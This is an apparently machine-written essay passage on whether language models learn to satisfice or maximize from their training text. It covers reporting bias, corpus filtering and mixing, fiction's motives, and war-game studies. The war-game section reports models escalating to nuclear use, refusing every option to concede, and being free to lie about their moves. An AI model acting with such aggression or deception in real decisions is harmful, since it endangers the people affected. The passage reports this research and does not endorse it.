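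Satisficing probably leaves similar traces. "I know it's silly, but I viewed forty flats" implies most people view far fewer. "I couldn't find a single decent place" implies the writer had a standard and might have stopped at the first flat to meet it. A language model can use much subtler clues than a fixed list of phrases would capture, so it could learn from such remarks that long searches are unusual. The remarks are less helpful for learning the stopping rule. A reader who knows that forty is too many still doesn't know whether five or fifteen is normal, or whether people stop because they have met their standard or because they are tired.

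Learning what is normal is also different from writing about it. A model that continues the story of the woman who viewed forty flats has to write about her, even if the text makes it clear that she is unusual.

### Models and the colors of bananas

Researchers have tested whether language models copy reporting bias, mostly on models that are old by 2026 standards. Color is a convenient test because everyone knows that bananas are yellow, but few people bother to write it. Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues found in *The World of an Octopus* (2021) that "green banana" is more than four times as common as "yellow banana" in Google's collection of digitized books.

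Paik and colleagues had online workers rate how often each of 521 objects comes in each of 11 colors, and compared the ratings with word counts and with the guesses of small language models such as GPT-2 and RoBERTa. The models' guesses had an average correlation of about 0.63 with the word counts (1 would be a perfect match), but only 0.40 to 0.43 with the human ratings. The models matched people slightly less well on objects that have one typical color, such as carrots. Writers put a color word directly before the names of these objects 5.6 percent of the time, and about 20 percent of the time for objects such as shirts and cars, which can be any color. The researchers concluded that training on text alone inherently limits what a model can learn.

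Larger models did much better. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-3 and Google's PaLM to complete sentences such as "It is known that most bananas have the color". After seeing five examples, the largest versions of both models named the right color for more than 80 percent of single-color objects, compared with 43.9 percent for guesses based on word counts. Without examples, GPT-3 got 71 percent right and PaLM 53 percent. Across all the objects, PaLM's correlation with human ratings rose from 0.53 to 0.66 between its smallest and largest versions, while its correlation with the word counts fell from 0.62 to 0.60.

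This is good evidence that a model can learn a fact people seldom state. It doesn't prove that a model can recover the fact from indirect clues alone. Liu and colleagues point out that the counts covered only a color directly before the object, and that longer passages may well state the usual color. They also suggest that the word "most" might help, since someone who mentions a green banana is unlikely to write that most bananas are green.

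That last possibility matters for moderation. The right answer to a question about the color of most bananas is the usual color, but someone writing a story about one banana may have good reason to make it green. Similarly, a large model could correctly answer that most tenants stop at the first decent flat, yet when continuing a tenant's blog, still describe exhaustive searches more often than they happen.

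### Likely and unlikely events

To learn about satisficing, a model needs to learn how likely different searches are, such as a tenant viewing forty flats, and not only that they are possible. Models have been less accurate at judging which events are likely than at telling possible events from impossible ones. *Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2022) tested this by checking which sentence in a pair each model gave the higher probability to. When one event was possible and the other impossible, as in "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher", the five models in the expanded version of the study gave the higher probability to the possible event in about 96 percent of pairs. When both events were possible but one was unlikely, as in "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny", they gave it to the likely event in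 only about 78 percent of pairs. Average human ratings favored the likely event in 95 percent. Larger models did better, but the largest, with 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), reached 84 percent.

The probability a language model gives a sentence depends on more than the event it describes. Rare words and length also lower it, so a low probability can mean that the sentence is oddly worded rather than that the event is rare. Kauf and colleagues found that swapping the two people in a sentence often changed the models' scores much less than it changed human ratings.

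Newer models show the same gap. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, tested 35 base models, including Llama 3 and Gemma 2, and found them worse at spotting unlikely events than impossible ones. The researchers then made the test harder by giving the impossible sentence a word that suited the topic. In one pair, a car was given a parking ticket either by a brake, which is impossible, or by an explorer, which is only unlikely. All the models did no better than chance on such pairs, rating the impossible sentence at least as likely as the other in half or more of them. Larger models often did worse than smaller ones. The sentences were deliberately tricky, but the results show that a model's predictions can depend more on a text's topic than on what is possible.

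The models may nonetheless contain better estimates of how likely events are than their predictions suggest. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) compares models' internal activity for probable and improbable sentences. The difference gives a scale for placing other sentences, and their positions correlate very well with people's judgments of how likely the events are. Further training might be able to use this knowledge, but the knowledge alone won't stop a base model from writing about rare events too often.

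### Asking for what people leave out

*Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent test of reporting bias, and it covers models that learn from pictures and captions. People seldom write captions about what is missing from a picture, or what happened before or after it. These gaps matter for satisficing because an account of stopping a search early is largely about things that didn't happen, such as the seventeen flats the tenant never viewed.

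Kamath and colleagues estimate that only about 0.1 percent of captions in LAION, a collection of images from the web, actually describe something absent, and about 0.2 percent describe an order in time. They tested 32 models trained on different amounts of this data. Larger models and more data didn't improve results on before and after, and barely improved them on negation. Commercial models from 2024 did much better on several tests, but the best still got only 65 percent of negation questions right, and their developers don't disclose enough about the training data to explain the difference. Captions written by GPT-4 seldom mentioned absence or order in time either, so adding machine-written text doesn't necessarily supply what is missing.

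Asking people directly worked much better. When Kamath and colleagues had people caption 100 pictures under ordinary instructions, 2 of the captions described something absent. When the researchers specifically asked for this, 52 did. Requiring longer captions mostly produced more of what people already tended to mention. If asked, tenants could presumably also say how many flats they viewed and why they stopped.

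## Who and what is in the training text

Suppose a tenant writes on her blog how many flats she viewed and why she stopped. Before a model can learn from the post, a crawler must find the page, several programs must keep it, and a developer must decide how much weight to give blogs like hers. Each step changes the mix of behavior in the text. The best records of these steps come from fully open models, whose developers release the training data along with the model. Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is one of the most thoroughly documented.

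### Who posts

Organizations run most websites. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) collected 10.3 million websites with English text and an "about" page, and used that page to work out who ran each site. Organizations ran about 7.7 million and individuals 2.6 million. Of the individuals' sites, 1.1 million mention a role in arts, design, entertainment, sports or media, far more than any other group of occupations. The sample misses blogs without an "about" page and people who post only on other people's sites, but it suggests that many individual site owners are presenting their work to the public. A wedding photographer's site, for example, might show her dozen best pictures but not the hundreds she rejected.

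Some people also write far more than others. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 tenants keep a blog and write 99 posts each, while the other 990 write one post each. The bloggers are 1 percent of the tenants but write half of the posts, so a model trained on those posts learns as much from them as from everyone else. Websites are also very uneven in size. In a sample of 200 billion tokens of web text, *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) counted about 18,500 sites with more than 1,000 pages each and 14.7 million with fewer. These counts don't show how many people wrote the pages, or whether prolific writers search longer than others before they choose. But whatever habits prolific writers have will appear many times in a model's training text.

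### From crawl to clean text

Most open training sets start from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of web pages. A crawler can't access private messages or phone calls, so it misses much of what people say to each other while they make ordinary choices.

*Olmo 3* (2025) describes how the developers filtered the model's web text. They began with 252.6 billion documents from 104 snapshots of the web, ending in December 2024. They used simple rules to remove spam and adult sites, documents that were too short or too long, documents full of symbols or repetition, and anything not in English. That left 38.8 billion documents, about 15 percent.

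The rule against short documents probably removes a larger share of satisficers' writing than of maximizers'. A page that says only "Took the third flat we saw, it's fine" is likely to be too short to keep, although the same words would be kept as a reply in a long forum thread. Someone who compared forty flats can easily reach the minimum length.

Next, the developers removed copies. Of the remaining documents, 67 percent were exact duplicates, and 23 percent of what was then left were near-duplicates. After also cutting repeated passages, they had 9.7 billion documents, about 4 percent of the original number. Removing copies reduces the share of text that many sites reprint, such as a news agency's report of a plane crash, though separately written articles about the same crash all stay in. Removing exact duplicates shrank the pool to a third of its size, which tripled the share of any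 document that existed in only one copy, such as a blog post that no other site reprinted. It is hard to say how much everyday writing benefited, because many of the copies came from crawling the same page more than once, which happens to blogs too.

Privacy rules remove some of the best evidence of what people actually choose. Olmo 3's training text also includes millions of PDFs, mostly academic. The developers removed PDFs containing personal information unless that type of document was meant for the public. This excluded bank statements, for example. Bank statements, leases and booking confirmations record ordinary choices whether or not anyone thought them worth writing about, so they are largely free of the reporting bias that affects blogs and news.

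### What quality filters look for

A quality filter is a program that scores pages so that developers can keep the high-scoring ones and discard the rest. To build one, developers often train a small program to distinguish text they consider good from a sample of ordinary web pages. The program then scores each new page by how closely it resembles the good text.

GPT-3's developers used a filter of this kind in 2020. In the version that Lucy and colleagues rebuilt, the good examples are Wikipedia articles, books and web pages that Reddit users had linked to. GPT-3's developers sampled pages according to their scores instead of setting a strict cutoff, so a low-scoring page could still get in.

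Newer filters use other standards for good text. The FineWeb-Edu filter is a small model trained to predict the ratings Meta's Llama 3 gave when asked how educational a page was. The DCLM filter scores text by its words and pairs of words. The examples of good text used to train it are mostly conversations with GPT-4, plus answers from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Olmo 3's developers used the same examples as DCLM and added two more collections of chatbot conversations.

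Wettig and colleagues measured how the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM filters change the mix of web text. They had a large model sort web pages into 24 topics and 24 formats, trained smaller models to reproduce its labels, and used these to label 200 billion tokens of text that had already been through rule-based cleaning and deduplication. Each filter then selected roughly the highest-scoring 15 percent. The table gives each format's percentage of the tokens.

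| Format | Before the filter | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blogs | 22.9 | 16.2 | 26.0 |
| Comment sections and discussion forums | 8.3 | 4.4 | 12.4 |
| User reviews | 1.9 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Question-and-answer forums | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| Product pages | 11.5 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| News articles | 9.0 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
| Essays and other professional nonfiction | 6.6 | 13.7 | 11.0 |
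| Encyclopedic articles | 3.6 | 15.2 | 6.9 |
| Academic writing | 2.7 | 9.7 | 4.9 |
| Creative writing | 1.9 | 1.3 | 5.4 |

Ordinary people are most likely to describe everyday choices in the formats in the first four rows, which make up 33.9 percent of the web text before filtering, 22.0 percent after FineWeb-Edu and 42.2 percent after DCLM. FineWeb-Edu removes nearly all user reviews, while DCLM favors forums, probably because chatbot conversations also consist of questions and answers. In the selection formula, these changes correspond to weights of about 0.55 and 1.4 on personal writing. By comparison, Gordon and Van Durme's counts imply a weight of roughly 18,000 for plane crashes over car crashes. The comparison is loose, but it suggests that people's decisions about what to write can distort the record far more than a developer's choice between these two filters.

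The mix of formats doesn't show which blogs a filter keeps, however. To find out how much this matters, Wettig and colleagues trained models on pages chosen at random, but in the same proportions of topics and formats as each filter's output. This gave 84 percent of FineWeb-Edu's improvement in average test scores but only 35 percent of DCLM's, so much of DCLM's benefit must come from selecting particular pages within each category. If the DCLM filter prefers blogs that read like a chatbot's answers, it will rank a guide to choosing a flat above a rambling account of taking the third one viewed. The guide probably also recommends a more thorough search than most tenants carry out. Such selection within a context would bias a model's predictions about flat-hunting.

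The FineWeb-Edu and DCLM filters also reduce the share of text on the topic that covers flat-hunting. Wettig and colleagues put renting, moving and furniture under home and hobbies, which falls from 5.9 percent of the text to 3.0 percent after FineWeb-Edu and 2.4 percent after DCLM. Science and technology rises from 4.1 percent to 15.8 and 8.4 percent, respectively.

### Whose writing scores well

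Lucy and colleagues applied ten filters, some meant to judge quality and others to recognize English, to one page from each site in their collection. If a developer used the GPT-3-style filter to drop the lowest-scoring tenth of pages, home inspectors would lose 33 percent of theirs and realtors 24 percent. If the developer instead kept only the top tenth, news correspondents would keep 38 percent of their pages, and essayists and historians 34 percent each. Dropping the lowest tenth with a filter whose good examples came only from Wikipedia would remove about a fifth of the pages by people who describe themselves as "momma" or "mama". Pages by people in more prestigious occupations tended to score higher, though the relationship was weak.

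Individuals' pages did slightly better than organizations' under every filter, though Lucy and colleagues had expected the opposite because organizations can pay editors. For instance, one set of simple rules removed 25.9 percent of individuals' pages and 28.3 percent of organizations'. Organizations' pages tended to be shorter and more repetitive, and many of them belonged to online shops.

Chatty personal blogs, meaning sites whose "about" pages featured words like "blog" and "like", were among the least affected by those simple rules. But three filters trained on books, Wikipedia or pages that Reddit and Wikipedia link to removed 16 to 21 percent of their pages, instead of 10 percent. Whether such blogs stay in the training text depends mostly on what the developer chose as good text.

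An earlier study, *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), tested GPT-3's filter on high school newspapers. According to Lucy and colleagues, the filter was more likely to rate text from wealthier, more educated and urban areas as high quality. The study argues that language systems behave as if their makers preferred text by "a narrow, powerful sector of society".

These results show that filters often favor people who write for a living, whose published work usually leaves out how they searched for an option. The results don't establish that these writers are less likely to satisfice, since a historian may take the first decent flat she sees, just as a home inspector may.

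### How much weight each source gets

After filtering, developers decide how much of each source to use. The next table shows each source's share of tokens, in percent, in the text available for the first stage of Olmo 3's training and in the mix the developers used.

| Source | Available text | Training mix |
|---|---|---|
| General web pages | 87.4 | 76.1 |
| Academic and other PDFs | 10.4 | 13.6 |
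| Computer code | 1.5 | 6.9 |
| Math web pages | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| Research papers with formulas | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The developers used each math page more than four times on average, but only about half of the general web text. A token from a math page therefore had roughly eight times the weight of one from a general web page, and a token of code had about five times the weight.

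Developers get these weights from experiments. Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, describe the method behind Olmo 3. They train many tiny models, each on a different mix, and measure how well each one predicts the correct answers to a set of test questions. From the results they estimate how any other mix would do, and then look for the mix $r$ that solves

$$\min_{r} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i(r)$$

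where $r$ lists the share of each source, $n$ is the number of tests, and $f_i(r)$ is the penalty on test $i$ for a model trained on that mix. A limit on repetition prevents small sources from taking over. In their main experiments, Chen and colleagues used 52 tests in math, code and commonsense questions. With text from web pages, this method favored science and software heavily in Olmo 3.

Everyday writing can therefore gain a larger share of the training mix only by improving scores on tests that are mostly about other things. When Wettig and colleagues chose a mix to do well on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, home and hobbies fell to 1.1 percent of the text, and social life, which covers family, friends and relationships, fell from 4.8 to 0.1 percent. When they used HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a short description, often of an everyday activity, the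 two topics rose to 16.5 and 6.1 percent. A developer who tested how well models predict when people stop searching might well end up with more writing about flat-hunting in the mix.

The developers of an earlier open model tried adding posts from the forum Reddit to its training text, and *OLMoE* (2024) reports no consistent improvement in test scores. They had no good explanation for this, but a developer who selects data by such scores has little reason to keep a source that doesn't raise them.

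Olmo 3's developers also repeated the pages their quality filter scored highest. In an example from the report, they drop the lowest-scoring 40 percent of pages and include the top 5 percent seven times. They did this separately for each topic, so flat-hunting pages were ranked against other pages about homes and hobbies instead of against physics papers. This keeps home-and-hobby pages in the data, but still favors those that most resemble explanations and chatbot conversations.

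### Books

Books were more prominent in the training text of early language models. BookCorpus, which developers used to train the first GPT and Google's BERT, contained free e-books of at least 20,000 words from Smashwords, a site for self-published authors. In *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research* (2021), Bandy and Vincent found that only 7,185 of BookCorpus's 11,038 books were unique. Romance made up 26.1 percent of the collection, fantasy 13.6 percent and vampire stories 5.4 percent. These shares depended partly on who was willing to give away a long book, and they bear little relation to how often the events in these stories happen in real life.

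Books make up a very small share of more recent open training sets. Using all of Dolma, a three-trillion-token collection from the Allen Institute, without weighting would give a mix of 83.5 percent web text, 13.8 percent code, 2.5 percent reference works and 0.2 percent books, according to *Dolma* (2024). Those figures exclude Dolma's social media text, which wasn't ready in time for the experiment. Olmo 3's first training stage has no separate collection of novels. Fiction still comes in through web text. Wettig and colleagues found that creative writing makes up about ten times as large a share of web text as books do of Dolma, though their category also includes poems and song lyrics.

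### Later stages and rewritten text

Many developers now change the mix during training. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) gives the planned mix for each stage of a recent model. General web text makes up 69.9 percent of the first stage, 25.8 percent of the second, and 10.5 percent of the last. The later stages are much shorter, so web text still accounts for about 60 percent of the tokens overall.

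In Olmo 3, web pages drop from 76.1 percent of the first stage of training to about 27 percent of the second. The second stage has only 100 billion tokens, compared with nearly 6 trillion in the first, but the developers chose them to improve particular skills. By the report's labels, about 58 percent of these tokens are synthetic, mostly math problems, code, quiz questions, instructions and examples of step-by-step reasoning. Language models generated much of this material. Any characters in it usually stop because they have solved a problem completely, so they have little occasion to settle for an option that is merely good enough.

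The developers also used Reddit in this stage. They selected academic forums and had GPT-4o mini rewrite posts and replies as multiple-choice questions, which supplied 5.9 percent of the tokens. These questions can preserve facts from a thread, but they are unlikely to preserve the parts useful for learning satisficing, such as the order in which someone considered the options and the point at which they picked one.

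It is uncertain how much this late material affects behavior. The *Olmo 3* report notes that question-and-answer data and similar material tends to have an outsized effect on test scores. But by then the model has been trained on several trillion tokens of web text, and a short period of training on math problems need not erase what it learned about how people talk about flats.

### What developers disclose

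It is unclear how far these figures apply to the leading commercial models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they reveal about their models. The average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40, and training data was among the subjects companies revealed least about. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were in a middle group that averaged 36. A closed developer could be using far more books or far less forum text than Olmo 3's developer did, and outsiders would have trouble finding out.

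Releasing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, doesn't necessarily reveal what text it was trained on. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked the documentation of 41 models or groups of models, none of them closed. Of these, 37 gave adequate information about the amount of training text, but only 3 described its subjects or types well enough to meet the paper's criterion. All 3 were among the 14 whose developers also released training code and data. Newer documentation isn't always more detailed. Meta's first Llama report named its sources and gave the share of each, but later Llama reports describe only broad categories.

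### How much everyday writing is left

The open corpora allow a rough estimate of how much of a model's training text is everyday writing. Blogs, comments, reviews and question-and-answer forums made up 33.9 percent of Wettig and colleagues' web text before filtering. If the web pages in Olmo 3's first training stage had the same share, these formats would account for about 26 percent of all tokens in that stage. The figure would be about 17 percent with FineWeb-Edu's mix of formats and 32 percent with DCLM's. Olmo 3's filter resembles DCLM's, but its developers also gave extra weight to science and software, so the true figure could differ.

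Much of this writing has nothing to do with everyday choices, since people also blog about politics and software. Home and hobbies, food, travel and social life together make up 17.6 percent of web text before filtering, 7.0 percent after FineWeb-Edu and 10.2 percent after DCLM. Wettig and colleagues found that topic and format were nearly independent in the unfiltered text. If we treat them as independent in the filtered text too, personal writing about these four topics makes up about 6 percent of web text before filtering, 1.5 percent after FineWeb-Edu and 4.3 percent after DCLM. These estimates may be low, because personal blogs probably cover food and family more often than other pages do, and because the four topics leave out choices of jobs, phones and doctors. But many of the posts counted, such as recipes and holiday diaries, don't describe a choice.

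Even the lowest of these shares, 1.5 percent, would be nearly 70 billion of the 4.5 trillion tokens of general web text in Olmo 3's mix, or several hundred thousand novels. A shortage of everyday writing is therefore unlikely to prevent a model from learning how people settle for good enough. What the writing leaves out matters more. A review usually describes the product someone bought but not the others they considered. An advice thread often lists the options but ends before the person asking has chosen. Threads in which that person returns to report what they chose, and why they stopped looking, may be a small part of the total.

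The existing audits don't measure how much of the training text records satisficing. Wettig and colleagues labeled pages by topic and format, Lucy and colleagues by who ran the site, and Bandy and Vincent by genre, and none of these labels describes how people decide. Wettig and colleagues' method could be adapted so that a large model labels a sample of blog posts and threads by whether each describes a choice, how many options the person looked at, and whether they stopped at the first acceptable one. A smaller model could then label a whole corpus, and comparing the labels before and after a quality filter would show how much the filter changes the share of text that records satisficing.

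## Goals and ruthlessness in fiction and professional writing

Audits of training text show how much fiction and professional writing it contains, but not how the people in it behave. Training on either kind could make a model less moderate than people are, since novels often follow someone who wants one thing badly, and strategy textbooks explain how to win. Studies of fiction support this worry less than one might expect. There is less evidence on professional writing, and the best of it comes from war games played by language models.

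### Everyday life in amateur fiction

Fiction is a small share of recent open training sets, but it describes things people rarely write down elsewhere, such as turning on the light when they enter a room. *Augur* (Fast, McGrath and colleagues, 2016) used such details to build a database of human behavior from 600,000 stories, containing more than a billion words, on Wattpad, a website for amateur writers. The stories were set in the modern world, in genres such as romance and urban fantasy.

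Augur searched for phrases in which a person does something, such as "he opens the fridge", and recorded which objects the writer mentioned within about 50 words. It gave higher scores to activities and objects that appeared together more often than expected by chance. It linked 54,075 activities to 13,843 objects and places. Given a plate, steak and broccoli, for example, Augur suggests eating or cooking.

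To find out how far fiction distorts these links, the researchers picked 100 objects at random and took the ten activities most closely linked to each. They asked five online workers to imagine a random person near the object 100 times and estimate how often that person would do each activity. For 84 percent of the activities, Augur's estimate was within 4 percentage points of the workers' average.

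That result is less impressive than it sounds. Ten activities share 100 points, so they average 10 points each. Augur's average error was 12.46 points, compared with 6.47 for an individual worker. Augur must therefore have been off by an average of about 57 points or more on the other 16 percent of activities.

Most of the large errors had little to do with drama. Characters "look" at clocks much more often than they "check the time", so Augur gave nearly all the weight to looking. A smaller group came from drama, such as Augur's prediction that cats mostly hiss. The stories also mention throwing a phone almost seven times as often as ignoring a call (3,783 times to 567), though some of those throws were probably undramatic.

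Fast and colleagues suggest that fiction differs from life mainly in its plots and situations, and less in what people do in them. Characters may be tried for murder unusually often, but they behave in court much as real people do. If so, a model trained on fiction could still predict behavior in ordinary situations fairly well.

The researchers also had a volunteer wear a camera for two hours while she did eight common activities, including walking, driving and buying things. On average across the activities, Augur detected 96 percent of the images that showed an activity, and 71 percent of its detections were correct. This is encouraging, but the test was small, and it measured whether a program can recognize what someone is doing. It did not measure when people stop searching.

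Characters in stories make many choices with no visible search. After a character calls a taxi, Augur's predictions include paying and telling the driver the address, but not comparing fares. The character may have settled for the first taxi company, or the writer may have skipped a dull comparison. Either way, a model trained on such scenes would learn to move on quickly from small choices, but not what would have made the taxi unacceptable.

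### What heroes and villains want

Augur covers what characters do from minute to minute. *Graphing Jane Austen* (Carroll, Johnson and colleagues, 2012) used a survey of readers to study what characters want over a whole novel. About 519 scholars and students of Victorian literature rated 435 characters from 144 British novels, from Jane Austen to E. M. Forster. They rated how important each of twelve motives was to each character, and the researchers statistically combined the twelve motives into five. In the table, 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it.

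| Motive | Male heroes | Female heroes | Male villains | Female villains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth, power and prestige | −0.03 | −0.26 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Learning, creating, making friends and helping others | 0.59 | 0.41 | −0.64 | −0.50 |
| Romance | −0.20 | 0.40 | −0.05 | −0.26 |
| Survival and routine work | 0.34 | −0.08 | 0.04 | −0.46 |
| Caring for children and other relatives | −0.11 | 0.34 | −0.61 | −0.14 |

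Villains care far more than heroes about wealth, power and prestige, and score above average on almost nothing else. Readers disliked them strongly. The heroes are generally quiet, friendly and conscientious. An earlier paper from the same project, *Portrayal of Personality in Victorian Novels* (Johnson, Carroll and colleagues, 2011), concludes that these novels largely match what modern psychologists know about personality, but put more emphasis on agreeableness, which skews them toward kindness.

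The survey covers mostly well-regarded novels from one country and period, and thrillers or vampire romances may be different. It measured what characters care about, but not how far they will go to get it. Someone can pursue love or knowledge without limit, so a model that learned to avoid villains' goals might still learn to pursue heroes' goals too hard.

*Pride and Prejudice* shows how a novel can include satisficing without recommending it. Elizabeth Bennet turns down Mr. Collins, a foolish clergyman with a secure income. Her friend Charlotte Lucas accepts him because he meets her aspiration level, which is a comfortable home. Elizabeth has a higher standard, but she isn't maximizing either, since she doesn't try to compare every available man. She accepts Mr. Darcy once he meets her standard. Because she ends up with a happier marriage and a much larger house than Charlotte, a reader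 could easily conclude that it is better to hold out.

### Whether stories teach ruthlessness

Driven characters are common in fiction, but many come to a bad end. In *Moby-Dick*, Captain Ahab hunts a single whale until it sinks his ship and kills nearly everyone aboard. His first mate, Starbuck, would rather collect whale oil and go home. A model trained on the novel learns from both men, though Ahab influences the plot more.

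Training a model to predict text makes Ahab's orders more probable in their context and the shipwreck more probable in its own. Ahab's death doesn't make his orders less probable, though a person may take it as a warning. Suppose that 30 of 100 main characters are ruthless, and 27 of those 30 come to ruin. A model that has learned these proportions will make about 30 percent of its new main characters ruthless, and would do the same if only 3 of the 30 came to ruin. The number who come to ruin affects what the model writes later in the story.

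Punishment and disapproval can still affect a model's behavior through context. Suppose 60 of the 100 main characters are introduced as kind, and only 2 of those 60 turn out to be ruthless. Given an opening about a kind person, the model would continue with ruthless behavior only about 3 percent of the time. Carroll and colleagues' results suggest that novels contain many examples of this association, because their power-seekers are seldom likable. An assistant trained to be friendly might therefore be less likely to seek power. By the same reasoning, a prompt that made the model sound like a villain could also lead it to act like one. Unlike character ratings, experiments that add or remove stories in training can test such effects directly.

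Text adventure games are useful here because they show the options a player didn't take, which novels usually leave out. Pan and colleagues built a benchmark called MACHIAVELLI from such games in 2023. According to *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025), its labels cover three kinds of unethical behavior: seeking power, breaking any of thirteen ethical rules, and disutility. For a set of $k$ playthroughs, the power score is

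$$\text{Power} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(E_{\text{watts}} + E_{\text{money}} + E_{\text{wellbeing}} + E_{\text{influence}}\right)$$

where each $E$ adds up the labels for one kind of power over all the scenes in playthrough $i$.

These labels describe what happens when a player makes certain choices, so they can't measure how often fictional people are ruthless. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* also focuses on the ten of 30 test games with the widest coverage of ethical labels, so its selection is even less typical of fiction. But similar labels could help measure moderation. A character with limited wants would stop gaining money partway through a game even though the menu still had ways to earn more. Researchers could look for that pattern in stories and games.

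### Why professional writing seldom describes settling

People usually open a manual with a goal already in mind. Someone reading a guide to negotiating rent wants to pay less, so the author states that aim and gives the most effective methods. The author has little reason to add that many tenants accept the first figure because they dislike haggling. Likewise, a book on chess openings needn't cover when to stop caring about winning.

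Another problem with case studies is that writers often choose the cases for their results. A business school is more likely to study a company that cut its costs by half than one that cut them by 5 percent. The account is also written after the decision, when the people involved have reasons to defend it. Suppose a purchasing manager accepts the third quote because it meets the specification. If she reports that she chose the supplier offering "the best value", she describes satisficing as maximizing, even without meaning to mislead anyone. Simon thought that firms satisfice, but a model might not learn this from their reports.

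Strategy texts often assume an opponent who will exploit any weakness. That assumption is reasonable in chess and sometimes in war, but it removes one of the main reasons for settling for a good enough option, which is that in ordinary life nobody punishes a person for taking a decent flat instead of the best one.

Professional writing, however, contains many explicit standards for when something is good enough. Building codes set minimum widths for stairs, engineering drawings give tolerances, and recipes describe what the finished dish looks like, such as a golden top. A model could learn from these that a task has a finishing point, perhaps more easily than from novels. But these documents usually leave out how someone arrived at the standard and how many alternatives they examined. The argument that manuals and case studies seldom describe settling is plausible, but none of the studies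 discussed here measured how often they do.

### Language models in war games

War games are a useful case because much of the relevant professional literature is about escalation, an increase in the intensity of a conflict. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had language models run eight fictional nations for 14 turns, with the same model controlling all eight in each game. Every turn, the model chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack, and another model summarized the consequences.

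The researchers scored each action by its severity, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear escalation, with 0, 4, 12 and 28 in between. They tested five models ten times each in three scenarios, which began with an invasion, a cyberattack or, in the neutral scenario, no incident. These are the results for the neutral scenario.

| Model | Violent non-nuclear actions (%) | Nuclear actions (%) | Average escalation score |
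|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 9.78 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.00 | 0.21 | 20.87 |
| Claude 2.0 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 4.79 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 2.58 | 0.20 | 4.44 |
| GPT-4 base model | 5.65 | 7.08 | 19.10 |

All five models escalated at the start, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation over the 14 turns in any scenario. They also tended to build up their armies, although they could disarm and doing so had benefits in the game. Average scores were higher at the end than at the beginning, but most of these increases could have been due to chance.

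The base model matters most for inheritance because it had no post-training. It once justified a nuclear attack by saying, "We have it! Let's use it." Its 7 percent rate of nuclear actions is alarming but could partly reflect confusion, since a program choosing at random would also pick a nuclear action about 7 percent of the time if two of the 27 actions were nuclear. The rate is therefore weak evidence that the training text taught the model to favor nuclear war, and no evidence that the text taught restraint. The four models with post-training used nuclear weapons much less often, which suggests that post-training produced much of their caution in this setting.

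Newer models escalated much more in a different game. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced their intended moves, and were free to lie.

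At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in all but one of the games (95 percent), and 76 percent of games reached threats of a strategic nuclear strike. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, which a rule that simulates accidents escalated to all-out war. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering, even when losing. The most accommodating action any model took was returning to the starting position, which made up 6.9 percent of actions.

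GPT-5.2 nevertheless showed something close to limited wants when a game had no deadline. In one such game, it aimed to recover lost territory while avoiding a slide into nuclear war. It lost all four open-ended games against other models. In its eight games with a deadline, it used nuclear weapons every time and won six. When it played itself without a deadline, neither side used a nuclear weapon in all 40 turns, while one side slowly lost ground.

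The rules penalized moderation. The side that chose the more aggressive action generally gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a large enough lead ended the game. One side's gain was the other's loss. The prompts added to the pressure. Claude read in one that its opportunity might not come again, and cited those words as a reason to press its advantage. Choosing not to concede in this game is therefore poor evidence that a model would refuse to settle in ordinary life.

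Neither study included human players. Rivera and colleagues cite earlier work in which people were more cautious in similar war games. Payne writes that Lamparth and colleagues directly compared models with national security experts in 2024 and found the models significantly more aggressive in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

### Whether the literature causes the escalation

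Rivera and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned to escalate from writing on international relations. They argue that most of this literature analyzes how nations escalate and offers few frameworks for de-escalation. They present this as a hypothesis for future experiments. If they are right, this is selection within a context, since a prompt about a military crisis leads a model to draw on this writing.

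Payne offers a similar explanation for the tactical nuclear strikes. Cold War strategists wrote extensively about tactical nuclear weapons as something a country could use, and models were probably trained on that writing. He also considers two other explanations: that models lack the fear that restrains people, and that they are calculating what will work. His results can't distinguish between the three explanations.

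Nuclear strategy is a particularly clear case of reporting bias. No country has used a nuclear weapon in a crisis between great powers, so detailed accounts of a nuclear war between them have to be imagined. A model could be trained on thousands of pages about limited nuclear strikes that contain no real example of one between great powers. The record also includes restraint. The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, which ended in a compromise, is one of the most closely studied episodes of the Cold War, and recordings of President Kennedy's advisers run to about 260,000 words.

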